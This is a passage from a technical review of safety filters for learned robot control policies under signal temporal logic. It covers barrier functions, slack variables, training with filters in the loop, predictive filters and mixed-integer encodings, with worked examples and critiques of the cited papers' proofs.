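Leaving a band of samples between the two groups unlabelled would remove the contradiction. In this example the band would need to be at least $2\alpha\epsilon = 0.1$ wide, which is plausible for a target region of radius 0.3. In the pendulum example it would need to be at least 0.6 wide, which is wider than the whole target region, so the grid would also need to be finer.

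Until someone repairs the condition, the simulations are ordinary tests, not instances of the theorem. All the plotted runs, including those for a pendulum with a choice between two angles, satisfied their formulas within the input limits. According to the paper, training has no general guarantee of convergence.

**BarrierNet.** Liu and colleagues train three networks together. One sets the barrier's time function and the initial multipliers $k_i$ from the starting state, another proposes actions, and the third adjusts the multipliers as the robot moves. The training objective combines the formula's robustness with the margin $\psi_{m-1}$, their measure of feasibility. The method removes the barrier for an "eventually" task as soon as the robot completes the task within its time interval, so the robot does not have to satisfy it again at the deadline.

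To avoid conflicts, the method requires the allowed sets of each pair of tasks to overlap when the earlier task ends. Pairwise overlap is not enough for three or more tasks, since three discs can overlap in pairs without sharing a common point. The condition also applies only to states, so two tasks whose sets overlap can still require opposite inputs.

The paper's feasibility theorem states that the QP has a solution wherever $\psi_{m-1} > 0$, because a large enough last multiplier makes the constraint easy to satisfy. This condition can hold even when the cart can no longer stop before the wall. With $k_1 = 1$, at 9.9 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, $\psi_1 = 0.1$, and the QP has a solution within the braking limit if $k_2$ is at least 79. But the cart needs 24.5 metres to stop, so the larger multiplier only postpones the failure. The theorem assumes that $\psi_{m-1}$ stays positive, but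 whether the actuators can keep it positive is what needs to be proved. The abstract describes the constraints as "strictly feasible", but according to a later remark in the paper, training encourages feasibility without strictly guaranteeing it.

Training the multipliers improved performance in the experiments. A double-integrator robot had to visit two regions within 5 seconds and avoid two obstacles. With untrained, randomly chosen multipliers, the robot reached the first region but missed the second. Trained multipliers that stayed constant during a run gave a best average robustness of about 0.45. Letting them vary during the run raised this to about 0.6, and adding the feasibility margin to the objective raised it to about 0.7. Without that margin, some training iterations produced controllers that violated the input limits.

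With constant multipliers, several plotted trajectories went through an obstacle even after training. The QP contained a barrier for that obstacle, but the controller updated its action only every 0.1 seconds, and the paper leaves violations between updates to future work. BarrierNet is also less separate from the policy than the other filters, because the network that proposes the actions trains together with the QP. Someone who already has a policy could keep it fixed and train only the barrier parameters, but the paper does not test this.

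### Slack variables

A simpler way to ensure that the QP has a solution is to let the filter break the barrier condition at a price. With a slack variable $\delta \ge 0$ and a penalty $p$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot b \ge -\gamma b - \delta, \quad \|u\| \le u_{\max}.$$

This always has a solution, because $\delta$ can be as large as necessary. If $\delta$ never exceeds some $\epsilon$ during the run, the invariance proof changes only slightly:

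$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\gamma t} b\big) = e^{\gamma t}(\dot b + \gamma b) \ge -\epsilon e^{\gamma t},$$
$$b(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t} b(0) - \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma}\big(1 - e^{-\gamma t}\big) \ge -\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma} \quad \text{if } b(0) \ge 0.$$

In the running example, $b$ equals $h$ at the deadline, so the robot ends up at most $\epsilon/\gamma$ outside the target region. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, that is 0.1 units. A designer who knows $\epsilon$ beforehand can aim for a region of radius 4.9 instead of 5, and the robot will satisfy the original formula.

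It is difficult to know $\epsilon$ beforehand because the optimisation chooses $\delta$ during the run. Suppose the robot with a top speed of 0.25, whose task is impossible, uses the linear barrier with a penalty so heavy that it drives straight at the target. The QP has a solution at every step, but the barrier falls by $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$ per second and the robot finishes 1.25 units outside the region. The slack grows to about 0.71 by the deadline, so the bound gives $b \ge -1.42$. This is correct, but it only confirms after the fact that the robot failed.

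A larger $\gamma$ seems to tighten the bound, but it also increases the slack the robot needs once $b$ is negative. With $\gamma = 5$, the slack reaches 6.3 and the bound becomes $-1.27$. The robot still finishes 1.25 units short.

If the inputs are unlimited, a designer can bound the slack in advance. Suppose the policy's proposals never exceed length $U$. In the running example, the proposal then misses the barrier condition by at most $U + 1/3 - \gamma b$. The optimisation covers a fraction $1/(1+p)$ of this shortfall with slack and corrects the rest through the action. Solving for the largest slack that is consistent with $b \ge -\epsilon/\gamma$ gives

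$$\epsilon = \frac{U + 1/3}{p}.$$

For $U = 1$ and $p = 100$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.013, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the robot misses the region by at most 0.027 units. Under the formula, slack also increases when the policy pushes harder against the barrier, even if the filter could have enforced the condition exactly. Penalizing $\delta$ itself instead of its square avoids this unnecessary slack if the penalty is large enough.

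With limited inputs, the designer has to show that, at every state the robot may reach, some admissible action keeps the shortfall below $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0$, this is the definition of a valid barrier, so the designer still has to do this analysis when the filter uses slack.

When several barriers compete, the designer must also decide which may have slack. Buyukkocak and colleagues suggest relaxing the sequential barrier when the worst-case distances rule out every order, since the task may still be possible. In their comparison on the line with two targets, an earlier method relaxed the barrier for the later task instead, and the robot missed that task's deadline.

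## Attaching the filter to a learned policy

Once the designer has a valid barrier, the filter runs as a short loop around the policy. Each control step has six parts:

1. Observe the state $x$ and the time $t$ since the formula's clock started.
2. Query the policy for a proposed action and convert it to the units that the barrier uses.
3. Select the active barriers. Drop any whose interval has ended or whose task the robot has completed, and add any that an event has triggered.
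4. Solve the QP.
5. Apply the solution until the next step.
6. Log the proposed action, the applied action, the value of $b$ and any slack.

The loop uses only the policy's output, so the policy can be a black box. The log shows how much of the robot's behaviour comes from the policy and how much from the filter.

For a numerical case, take the barrier $b = 10 - t/3 - \|x-(10,0)\|$ from the running example with $\alpha(r) = r$. The policy now proposes $(-0.4, 0.2)$, which backs away from the target while drifting upwards. When the robot is on the horizontal axis to the left of the target, the gradient of $b$ is $(1,0)$, and the constraint is

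$$u_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{3} - b.$$

| Time | Position | $b$ | Constraint | Proposed action | Applied action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | (2.5, 0) | 10 − 2 − 7.5 = 0.5 | $u_1 \ge -0.167$ | (−0.4, 0.2) | (−0.167, 0.2) |
| 9 s | (3, 0) | 10 − 3 − 7 = 0 | $u_1 \ge 0.333$ | (−0.4, 0.2) | (0.333, 0.2) |

At second 6, the filter slows the retreat but still allows it. At second 9, the robot is half a unit closer to the target, but the correction is about three times as large (0.733 instead of 0.233) because the disc's radius has shrunk by one unit since second 6. The filter doesn't change the upward motion at either time, because upward motion at these positions has no first-order effect on the distance to the target.

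### Adding a filter to a finished policy

The simplest arrangement is to train the policy normally and switch the filter on at deployment. Fawn and Scheutz (2025) do this in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* for a simulated robot arm that moves an object across a table. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a randomised policy (the actor) together with a network that predicts future reward (the critic). The table was empty during training, and the filter has to keep the arm away from obstacles that appear later.

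The policy outputs a force, but the filter works with velocities, so the loop multiplies the force by a constant to get a proposed velocity. The filter corrects this velocity if necessary, and the loop converts the result into a new position target for the arm's controller.

The constraint comes from a function $V$ on a grid over the table. $V$ is 0 on the goal cells and 1 on the obstacle cells. Everywhere else it solves Laplace's equation, $\nabla^2 V = 0$, which on a grid makes each cell's value the average of its neighbours' values. The filter finds the velocity closest to the proposed one that satisfies

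$$\nabla V(x)^{\top} u \le -kV(x), \qquad k > 0.$$

$V$ must therefore keep decreasing, which steers the arm away from the obstacles and towards the goal. This requirement is stricter than a barrier condition, which would let the policy stop the arm in open space.

The formulas that define the goal and the obstacles may contain "always" and "eventually" with time intervals, but $V$ has no time argument, so the intervals do not affect the controller. The condition guarantees only that $V$ decays exponentially, so, like a fixed barrier, it cannot enforce a deadline. Fawn and Scheutz say their fragment covers only spatial constraints. A constraint that starts or ends during the run needs a new $V$, and computing it could take longer than a short interval.

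Another problem is that $V$ can be flat, despite the claim that it never is. A harmonic function has no peaks or valleys inside its domain, but it can have saddle points. Under the paper's definition, $V$ also takes its maximum value along the edge of the workspace, so even a single obstacle away from the edge creates a saddle. The gradient is zero there, so the condition becomes $0 \le -kV$, which no velocity satisfies. The required speed grows without limit near the saddle.

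The authors call their demonstration a proof of concept and leave quantitative evaluation to future work. The demonstration shows that a filter can be connected to an existing policy through a shared velocity command, without retraining the policy, but it does not measure how reliably the combination works.

A policy trained without the filter can also behave badly once the filter is attached. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor with such a policy, and it tracked its reference path poorly when they switched the filter on. One cause of such behaviour is chattering, in which the policy repeatedly drives the system towards a constraint and the filter repeatedly corrects it.

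### Training with the filter in the loop

If the filter also runs during training, the policy learns on the system it will later control. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this eliminated constraint violations during training, reduced chattering and improved the filtered policy's final performance. The policy also needed less data because it did not explore states that the filter blocks. They used a predictive filter, but their changes to training do not depend on the type of filter.

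One of these changes is to draw random starting states for each episode until the filter's optimisation has a solution, because a random state may already make the task impossible. If the task has a deadline, the starting state must also leave enough time to complete it. A policy trained with the filter can come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

Training raises a bookkeeping question. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With a filter in the loop, the record could contain either the proposed action or the applied one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse the two corresponding views of the filter, as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Both work if the designer applies them consistently:

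| | Filter belongs to the environment | Filter belongs to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action | Proposed | Applied |
| What the critic predicts | Reward after proposing an action to the filtered robot | Reward after applying an action to the robot itself |
| Next action in the critic's training target | Proposed | Proposed, then filtered |

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own actions, must store the proposed action. These algorithms raise the probability of actions that turned out well, so they need the action the policy drew. In the example at second 9, the policy drew $(-0.4, 0.2)$ and might have given $(0.333, 0.2)$ almost no probability. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from other controllers' data, may store either the proposed or the filtered action.

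A critic that models the unfiltered robot should learn from the applied action, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never happened. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason for always using the applied action, but if the filter is part of the environment, the outcome does follow from the proposed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the applied-action scheme consistently in SAC. Its buffer stores both the proposed and applied actions, its critic trains on the applied one, and the next action passes through the filter before the critic evaluates it. Storing both is the safest choice because the designer can switch schemes later.

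If the filter enforces a deadline, the record must also include the time. Suppose the robot is at $(3,0)$ and the policy proposes $(-0.4, 0.2)$. At second 6, $b = 1$ and the filter leaves the action unchanged, but at second 9 it turns the robot around. A critic that receives only the position cannot distinguish these cases. The policy and the critic therefore both need the time as an input, and the list of outstanding tasks if there are several.

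### Proposals that the learner cannot tell apart

At second 9, the filter also turns $(0.3, 0.2)$ and $(-4, 0.2)$ into $(0.333, 0.2)$. All these proposals earn the same reward, so the learner gets no hint that one was nearly acceptable and another far off. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter belongs to the policy and the training gradient passes through it, the effect is visible in the matrix of derivatives

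$$\frac{\partial u_{\text{applied}}}{\partial u_{\text{prop}}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The horizontal part of the gradient disappears, and the policy would need that part to learn to stop proposing actions that the filter corrects. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic has to learn from data that its prediction is flat in that direction. In the paper's experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the gradient passed through the filter, but with a suitable remedy that approach matched or beat treating the filter as part of the environment.

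The usual remedy is to penalise corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract

$$w\,\|u_{\text{prop}} - u_{\text{applied}}\|^2$$

from the reward, where $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses. In the running example, the correction at second 6 costs $0.054w$ and the one at second 9 costs $0.538w$, so the policy has a reason to leave for the target earlier. They tried other penalties, and this one worked best. But the policy then maximises a different reward from the one the designer wanted, and a large $w$ can make it avoid the edge of the allowed set even where going there would pay.

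### Whether filtering lowers the achievable reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training behind a filter costs nothing in the long run if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system to a state from which no policy can rule out a violation. The policy may propose anything, but the actions that reach the robot are then exactly the safe ones. If $\Phi(x,u)$ is the filter's output and $Q(x,u)$ the best total reward after applying $u$, it follows that

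$$\max_{u}\ Q(x, \Phi(x,u)) = \max_{u \text{ safe}}\ Q(x,u).$$

The best filtered policy therefore earns as much as the best policy that is safe by itself.

The tests used a simulated car on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. One filter checked each proposed action by simulating a fallback manoeuvre, and had no violations across five training runs per task. Another filter, which needed less computation and used a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. Final rewards matched or exceeded the baselines'.

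The theorem assumes a filter that does not change with time. For deadlines, the designer can meet this assumption by treating $t$ as part of the state. The theorem also assumes a perfect filter, which is harder to achieve because the shrinking disc rules out some paths that the formula allows. If the reward lies above the starting point, the filtered policy loses some of it however long it trains, which is a reason to use the largest workable barrier. The fallback in the car experiments does not carry over, because a parked car satisfies a collision constraint forever but will miss a deadline.

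### Recharging on time throughout training

Yüksel and colleagues trained SAC policies while a filter enforced an STL formula in every episode. Their simulated agent earns reward for reaching a goal region and staying there to monitor it. The reward does not depend on the formula, so only the filter makes the agent recharge. The filter uses sequential barriers with slack and gives priority to feasible visiting orders with fewer charger visits, which leaves more time for exploration. Each episode lasts 300 steps and starts from a random state for which a feasible order exists.

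The first task is to satisfy the recharging formula from the beginning of the report, $G_{[0,210]}F_{[0,90]}(\text{Charger}_1 \vee \text{Charger}_2)$. Both chargers drive back and forth along roads. The agent receives their current positions and velocities but not their future paths. When either charger is an option, the filter selects the one with the larger barrier value, which in this task is the nearer one.

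In the second task, two targets move at random and a single charger moves in a circle:

$$F_{[0,60]}G_{[0,10]}\text{Target}_1 \;\wedge\; F_{[150,180]}G_{[0,10]}\text{Target}_2 \;\wedge\; G_{[0,190]}F_{[0,110]}\text{Charger}.$$

The agent must reach each target within its time window and stay there for 10 steps. It must also never go more than 110 steps without recharging during the period the formula covers.

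During training, the agent satisfied the first formula 99.56 per cent of the time and the second 95.2 per cent. If these rates count episodes, it failed in about one episode in 230 and one in 21. Rewards in both tasks settled below those of an unfiltered agent, and were lower in the second task. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because any agent that recharges must leave the goal region. The paper does not compare the result with the best policy that satisfies the formula, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from a conservative filter. It also does not report how often the unfiltered agent satisfied the formulas.

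Most of the failures were late arrivals. When the agent was too slow to meet the barrier condition, the filter used its slack, and the agent reached the charger shortly after its deadline. The paper describes this as extending the deadline, with a proven limit on the delay. However, that limit is the slack bound, whose size is known only after the run. An extension also doesn't help a drone whose battery lasts exactly 90 steps.

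The proof of that limit also has a gap. The agent moves according to $dx/dt = u + d$, where $d$ is an unknown disturbance of bounded size. The barrier accounts for $d$ by computing travel times at a reduced speed, but the QP constraint omits $d$, so a disturbance can push $b$ below zero while the slack is zero, contradicting the theorem. With a top speed of 0.5, a constant opposing disturbance of 0.1, a stationary target and $\alpha(r) = r$, an agent that moves only as fast as the filter requires can arrive almost a quarter of a second late without using any slack. Including the worst-case disturbance in the constraint would close the gap.

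The paper calls its learning "model-free", which is true of SAC but not of the whole system. The filter assumes that the agent can move in any direction at any moment, and it requires bounds on the agent's speed, the disturbance and the targets' speeds. The simulated agent has exactly these dynamics, so the satisfaction rates are weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a robot that has to turn or accelerate.

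The printed algorithm stores the applied action and leaves the update to the user's chosen learning algorithm. An ordinary SAC update would then evaluate the critic on proposed actions that the filter never lets through and for which the buffer has no examples. The paper also states that the method works with PPO and TRPO, but these are on-policy algorithms and would need the proposed action in the buffer instead.

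### The smallest correction now can cost more later

A safety filter makes the smallest possible change at each step, but this may not minimize the total change over time. Suppose the robot in the running example has a top speed of 0.5 and its policy always proposes standing still. A filter with the largest workable barrier and a very steep $\alpha$ does nothing for 5 seconds and then drives the robot at full speed for 10. The squared correction, added up over time, is $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$. Driving at $1/3$ for the full 15 seconds gives a smaller total of $15 \times (1/3)^2 \approx 1.67$.

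The comparison depends on how the designer measures the correction. If the measure is its size instead of its square, both plans total 5. And if standing still had a benefit, such as a reward available only at the start, waiting for 5 seconds could be the better plan even though its total squared correction is higher.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, build a filter that takes later corrections into account. They train a network $W(x)$ to estimate the total squared correction still to come from state $x$, assuming the best possible sequence of corrections. At each step $k$, the filter keeps the barrier condition as a hard constraint and adds a soft one:

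$$W(x_{k+1}) - W(x_k) + \|u_k - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \le \eta + \delta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a tolerance and $\delta \ge 0$ is a penalized slack variable. The left side measures how much an action adds to the estimated total cost. It would be zero for an ideal action and a perfect $W$. Since only the soft constraint depends on the network, a bad estimate can make the corrections inefficient but cannot disable the barrier constraint.

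In a simulated test, a quadrotor flew past two spherical obstacles. In one run, the first proposed action met the barrier condition, so the ordinary filter left it unchanged. The new filter changed the action, which had a correction cost of 0.72 and lowered the estimated future cost by about the same amount. Over the whole run, the total correction cost was 218.0 with the ordinary filter and 93.6 with the new one.

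| Filter | Mean total correction cost, 100 test runs | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| With learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Predictive, 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The new filter did better than the ordinary one in every test run, and two more networks trained from different starting weights gave similar savings. This is good evidence that the one-step rule can be wasteful, but it comes from a narrow setting in which the obstacles never moved and the filtered controller was fixed and hand-designed. $W$ is specific to that controller, so it would keep going out of date if the policy were still learning. For an STL task, $W$ would also need the time and the outstanding tasks as inputs.

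The smallest correction that keeps the robot safe can also stop it. If a policy heads straight for its goal and an obstacle is directly in the way, the filter removes the forward motion and leaves no other motion. The stalled robot satisfies "always avoid the obstacle" but fails any "eventually" task that requires it to get past the obstacle. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study such stalling points in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. In a simulation with five obstacles, their initial controller had three stable stalling points, which attracted nearby trajectories. They then jointly tuned the controller, the slope of $\alpha$ and the weights in the QP's objective, and all the sampled trajectories reached the goal. The method covers linear controllers for linear systems, so it does not apply directly to a neural policy.

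### Sampling and abrupt actions

The invariance proof assumes that the barrier condition holds at every instant, but the loop checks it only once per step. At second 9 in the running example, the robot is on the edge of the disc and the filter applies $(0.333, 0.2)$. If the robot holds this action for a full second, it ends up 6.670 units from the target's centre, but the disc's radius is then 6.667. The horizontal motion exactly matches the disc's shrinkage, so the small upward motion carries the robot outside.

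The designer can bound this error. Let $\Delta t$ be the length of a step, $v$ the robot's greatest sideways speed relative to the direction of the target, and $D$ the smallest distance from the target's centre at which the robot can be near the edge. For $\alpha(r) = r$ and $\Delta t \le 1$,

$$b_{k+1} \ge (1 - \Delta t)\,b_k - \frac{(v\,\Delta t)^2}{2D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_k \ge -\frac{v^2\Delta t}{2D}$$

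at every step if $b_0 \ge 0$. With $v = 1$, $D \approx 5$ and ten steps per second, the robot is never more than about 0.01 units outside the disc at a sampling time. Letting the disc shrink to slightly less than 4.99 instead of 5 makes up for it.

A steep $\alpha$ is more dangerous. For $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$, the factor $1 - \Delta t$ becomes $1 - \gamma\,\Delta t$, which is negative if $\gamma\,\Delta t > 1$. With $\gamma = 20$ and ten checks per second, the filter lets a robot at $b = 0.5$ reduce $b$ at 10 units per second, so a fast enough robot can reach $b = -0.5$ by the next check. The gain and the sampling rate therefore have to be chosen together.

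Autenrieb and colleagues avoid the derivative and impose a condition on the next sampled state, which for a moving set would read

$$b(x_{k+1}, t_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,b(x_k, t_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

This condition guarantees $b \ge 0$ at every sampling time if the model is exact, but it may no longer be linear in $u$. In the running example, it confines the next position to a disc, which is a convex but nonlinear constraint. It also doesn't check the motion between samples, so the simulation measures that separately. In the run with the costs of 218.0 and 93.6, the ordinary filter's smallest clearance from an obstacle was 0.062 metres at the sampling times and 0.060 metres between them.

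Whether the gaps between samples matter depends on the formula. An "eventually" requirement is met if the robot is in the region at one sampling time within the interval, but an "always" requirement must also hold between samples. Yüksel and colleagues define their trajectories only at whole time steps, so a robot could leave a region and return between two steps and still pass the check.

The proof also assumes that the controller is locally Lipschitz in the state, which conflicts with abrupt policy outputs. SAC samples its actions during training, so consecutive proposals can differ widely even if the robot has barely moved. The filtered action then jumps too, even if the QP is well behaved. In a digital loop, the action is constant within each step, so the robot's path still exists, but the guarantee has to come from a step-by-step argument like the bound above. That bound holds however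 much the proposals jump, as long as the sideways speed is bounded.

Designers often smooth a jumpy policy to protect the actuators, but the smoothing has to come before the filter. For example, if the filter requires $u_1 \ge 0.333$ at second 9 and the previous applied action had $u_1 = -0.167$, averaging these two values after filtering gives 0.083, which violates the constraint the QP just enforced. If the hardware limits how fast the action can change, the designer should include that limit in the model used to build the barrier.

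## Filters that predict the future before correcting an action

Finding a valid $b$ is the hardest part of a barrier filter when the machine has inertia or the formula has many alternatives. A predictive safety filter replaces $b$ with a search. At every step, it uses a model of the system to search for a complete plan that satisfies the requirement and starts with an action close to the policy's proposal. It applies only the first action of the plan, then measures the new state and plans again.

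### Plans that end somewhere safe

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the basic form for a system that must stay in a set $X$ of permitted states, with inputs from a set $U$:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{prop}} - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_i \in X,\quad x_N \in S_f.$$

Here $x_0$ is the measured state and $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. Only $u_0$ appears in the cost. The plan includes the later inputs to ensure that the system can continue safely after $u_0$. If the proposed action can start a safe plan, the cost is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

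The last constraint prevents a plan from ending just before an unavoidable accident. Some known controller must be able to keep the system in the terminal set $S_f$ forever, within the input limits. For the cart that brakes at up to 2 m/s², standing still in front of the wall qualifies. If $S_f$ contains only these standstill states, a 3-second plan limits the cart to 6 m/s, however far away the wall is, and a 6-second plan limits it to 12 m/s. A small terminal set therefore restricts the policy without making the filter less safe, and a longer plan relaxes the restriction but takes more computation.

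The terminal set also gives recursive feasibility. Suppose the filter has found the inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and applies $u_0$. At the next step, $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ are still available and lead to the same final state in $S_f$. Adding one input from the terminal controller keeps the system in $S_f$ for one more step, which completes a new plan of length $N$. The solver therefore always has at least one feasible plan, though it may find a better one.

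The argument requires an exact model. If a gust of wind pushes the system to a state with no feasible plan, the filter has no output. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this by first computing the smallest constraint violations that make a plan possible, then filtering with the constraints relaxed by those amounts. They prove that, with suitably tightened constraints and a barrier function on the last planned state, the system converges back to the states where the original filter works. Robust variants instead leave a margin in advance for disturbances of a known size.

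The same scheme handles a deadline, except that the requirement applies to the whole plan. Suppose the robot in the running example has a top speed of 0.5, makes one decision per second and follows a policy that proposes $(0, 0.5)$, straight up at full speed. The plan runs until second 15. The formula requires nothing after that, so the plan needs no terminal set. A plan that satisfies the formula exists exactly when the robot's distance from the target's centre is at most $12.5 - t/2$. This is the same region that the largest workable barrier gives, but the designer doesn't have to derive it.

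The filter leaves the first four proposals unchanged. At second 4 the robot is at $(0,2)$. Driving up for another second would put it 10.31 units from the centre, but by then it may be at most 10 units away, so the filter applies about $(0.29, 0.40)$ instead. From second 5 onwards, the only remaining plan is to drive straight at the target at full speed.

### Rules that apply afresh at every step

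Some requirements have no single deadline because they must hold from every moment onwards. Baird and Coogan, in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, build a predictive filter for them. In their example, a quantity $y$ should stay between 0.9 and 1.1, but it may leave this band for up to two seconds if it then stays inside for two seconds. With $p$ for "$y$ is in the band", the formula is

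$$\varphi = \neg p \Rightarrow F_{[0,2]}G_{[0,2]}\,p.$$

No fixed set of states can express this rule, because whether $y = 1.2$ is acceptable depends on how long $y$ has been outside the band.

Evaluating the formula from one moment takes up to four seconds of signal: two to return and two to settle. With steps of length $\Delta t$, the formula horizon is $h = 4/\Delta t$ steps. At any step, the results of evaluations that began up to $h$ steps ago may therefore still depend on what happens next. The filter includes them in its constraints:

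$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+N-1}} \|u_{\text{prop}} - u_t\| \quad \text{subject to}$$

- the system's dynamics and input limits,
- $\rho_\varphi(x,\tau) \ge 0$ for every $\tau$ from $\max(t-h,0)$ to $t+N-b$,
- the last $b$ planned states lie in $S$.

Here $\rho_\varphi$ is the usual robustness, with the minimum for "always" and the maximum for "eventually". (The paper prints these two the wrong way round.)

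Baird and Coogan call $S$ a persistently safe set. Once the last $b$ states lie in $S$, a known control strategy keeps the formula satisfied at every later step. Describing $S$ by several consecutive states helps for some formulas, but one state is enough here. The formula holds trivially if $y$ never leaves the band, so the designer can look for the largest part of the band in which the inputs can keep the system. The computation starts with all states in the band and repeatedly removes those from which no input leads to a remaining state.

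In the case study, $y$ is the position of a double integrator and the input is its acceleration, which is limited to between $-1$ and $1$. The first run starts at rest at $y = 1.1$ and takes one step per second. The nominal controller always proposes an acceleration of $1$. Working through the constraints by hand gives the following sequence.

| Second | $y$ | Velocity | Proposed | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
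| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At second 1, the system has enough speed to leave the band, and only full braking will bring it back in time. The state and the proposal are identical at seconds 0 and 4, but the filter changes the action only at second 4, because the excursion that began at second 2 requires $y$ to be in the band at seconds 4, 5 and 6. Without the constraints on past evaluations, the filter would accept the proposal at second 4, $y$ would leave the band again at second 6, and the formula evaluated from second 2 would fail.

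The table also shows a limit of working in discrete time. If $y$ moves steadily between samples, it leaves the band just after second 1 and returns at second 4, so it spends three seconds outside instead of two. Steps of 0.25 seconds reduce the excess to a quarter of a second. Sadraddini and Belta (2015) warn in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* that satisfying a formula at sampled times does not in general mean satisfying it in continuous time.

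Sadraddini and Belta had already combined constraints on past and future evaluations in a controller for linear systems with bounded disturbances. They prove that the formula always holds if the optimisation has a solution at every step, but they do not prove that a solution will exist. If there is no solution, their controller relaxes the predicates with slack variables. Baird and Coogan add the terminal set, which lets them prove that a solution exists.

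The proof uses the shifted plan again. The remaining inputs still satisfy all the evaluations the old plan covered, and the terminal strategy satisfies the new one at the end. But the new plan must also end in $S$, which the paper's definition of $S$ does not guarantee because it only requires the strategy to keep the formula satisfied. For example, suppose a train circles a safe track at a fixed speed and $S$ consists only of the station. The formula always holds, but if a plan ends at the station now, a plan of the same length made one second later ends just past it, so the optimisation has no solution. The designer can fix this by also requiring the strategy to keep the last $b$ states in $S$. The set in the case study has this property by construction.

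Baird and Coogan describe their method as sound and complete. The encoding of the formula is complete, but the whole filter is not, because it rejects safe behaviour that cannot reach $S$ within $N$ steps.

### The mixed-integer program

To solve the filter's optimisation, the program has to choose when and how to satisfy the formula. Binary variables represent these choices. For the running example with one-second steps, $z_k = 1$ can mean "be in the target region at second $k$":

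$$\|x_k - (10,0)\| \le 5 + M(1 - z_k), \quad k = 5,\dots,15, \qquad \sum_{k=5}^{15} z_k \ge 1.$$

$M$ is a number larger than any distance that can occur, so the constraint has no effect when $z_k = 0$. When $z_k = 1$, the robot must be within 5 units of the target's centre at second $k$. The constraint on the sum requires at least one arrival time. "Or" works in the same way as "eventually", with one variable for each alternative. "And" and "always" need no choice, so the program imposes all their constraints. For nested formulas, the encoding applies these rules from the outermost operator inwards.

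Once the binary variables are fixed, the remaining problem is convex if the dynamics are linear and each predicate describes a convex region. With conditions of the form $h \ge 0$, this requires concave predicate functions. The paper assumes convex ones, but the predicates it uses are linear, so they are both convex and concave. "Stay outside the zone" describes a nonconvex region, which a designer can handle by replacing the zone with a polygon and requiring the robot to be beyond at least one of its sides.

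The number of combinations can double with each binary variable, and the general problem is NP-hard. Baird and Coogan use a modified version of stlpy, an open-source library whose encoding needs no extra binary variables for "and". For "or", the number of extra binary variables grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives, so four are enough for the eleven arrival times above.

| Nominal input | Formula | Step length | Computing time per step |
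|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | Band rule | 1 s | 0.0099 s |
| Constant 1 | Band rule | 0.25 s | 0.043 s |
| Slow oscillation | Band rule with a rule about the past | 1 s | 0.011 s |
| Slow oscillation | Band rule with a rule about the past | 0.25 s | 0.049 s |

These times are from a 2022 laptop. The slowest case uses about a fifth of the available 0.25 seconds. Increasing the steps per horizon from four to sixteen made the computation only about four times slower, far less than in the worst case. However, the system has two state variables and one input, and the formula spans four seconds. The recharging formula $G_{[0,210]}F_{[0,90]}(\text{charger})$ spans 300 steps even when it has to hold only once, so these measurements give little evidence about whether the method could handle it in real time.

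All the reported runs satisfied their formulas. One run started at $y = 0$, well outside the band, which the formula permits because it allows two seconds to return. From rest, the system can travel exactly one unit and stop in that time, so it reaches the band with little margin.

### Rewriting the formula as time passes

The filter so far stores the last $h$ states and evaluates the formula on them again at each step. Formula progression avoids this by rewriting the formula after every observation, so that it states only what remains to be done. Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025), in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, adapt the technique to STL with a few rules. With one-second steps:

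- A predicate becomes "true" or "false", depending on the current state.
- $F_{[a,b]}\psi$ with $a > 0$ becomes $F_{[a-1,b-1]}\psi$, because the interval is now one second closer.
- $F_{[0,b]}\psi$ becomes "either what remains of $\psi$ after the current observation, or $F_{[0,b-1]}\psi$".
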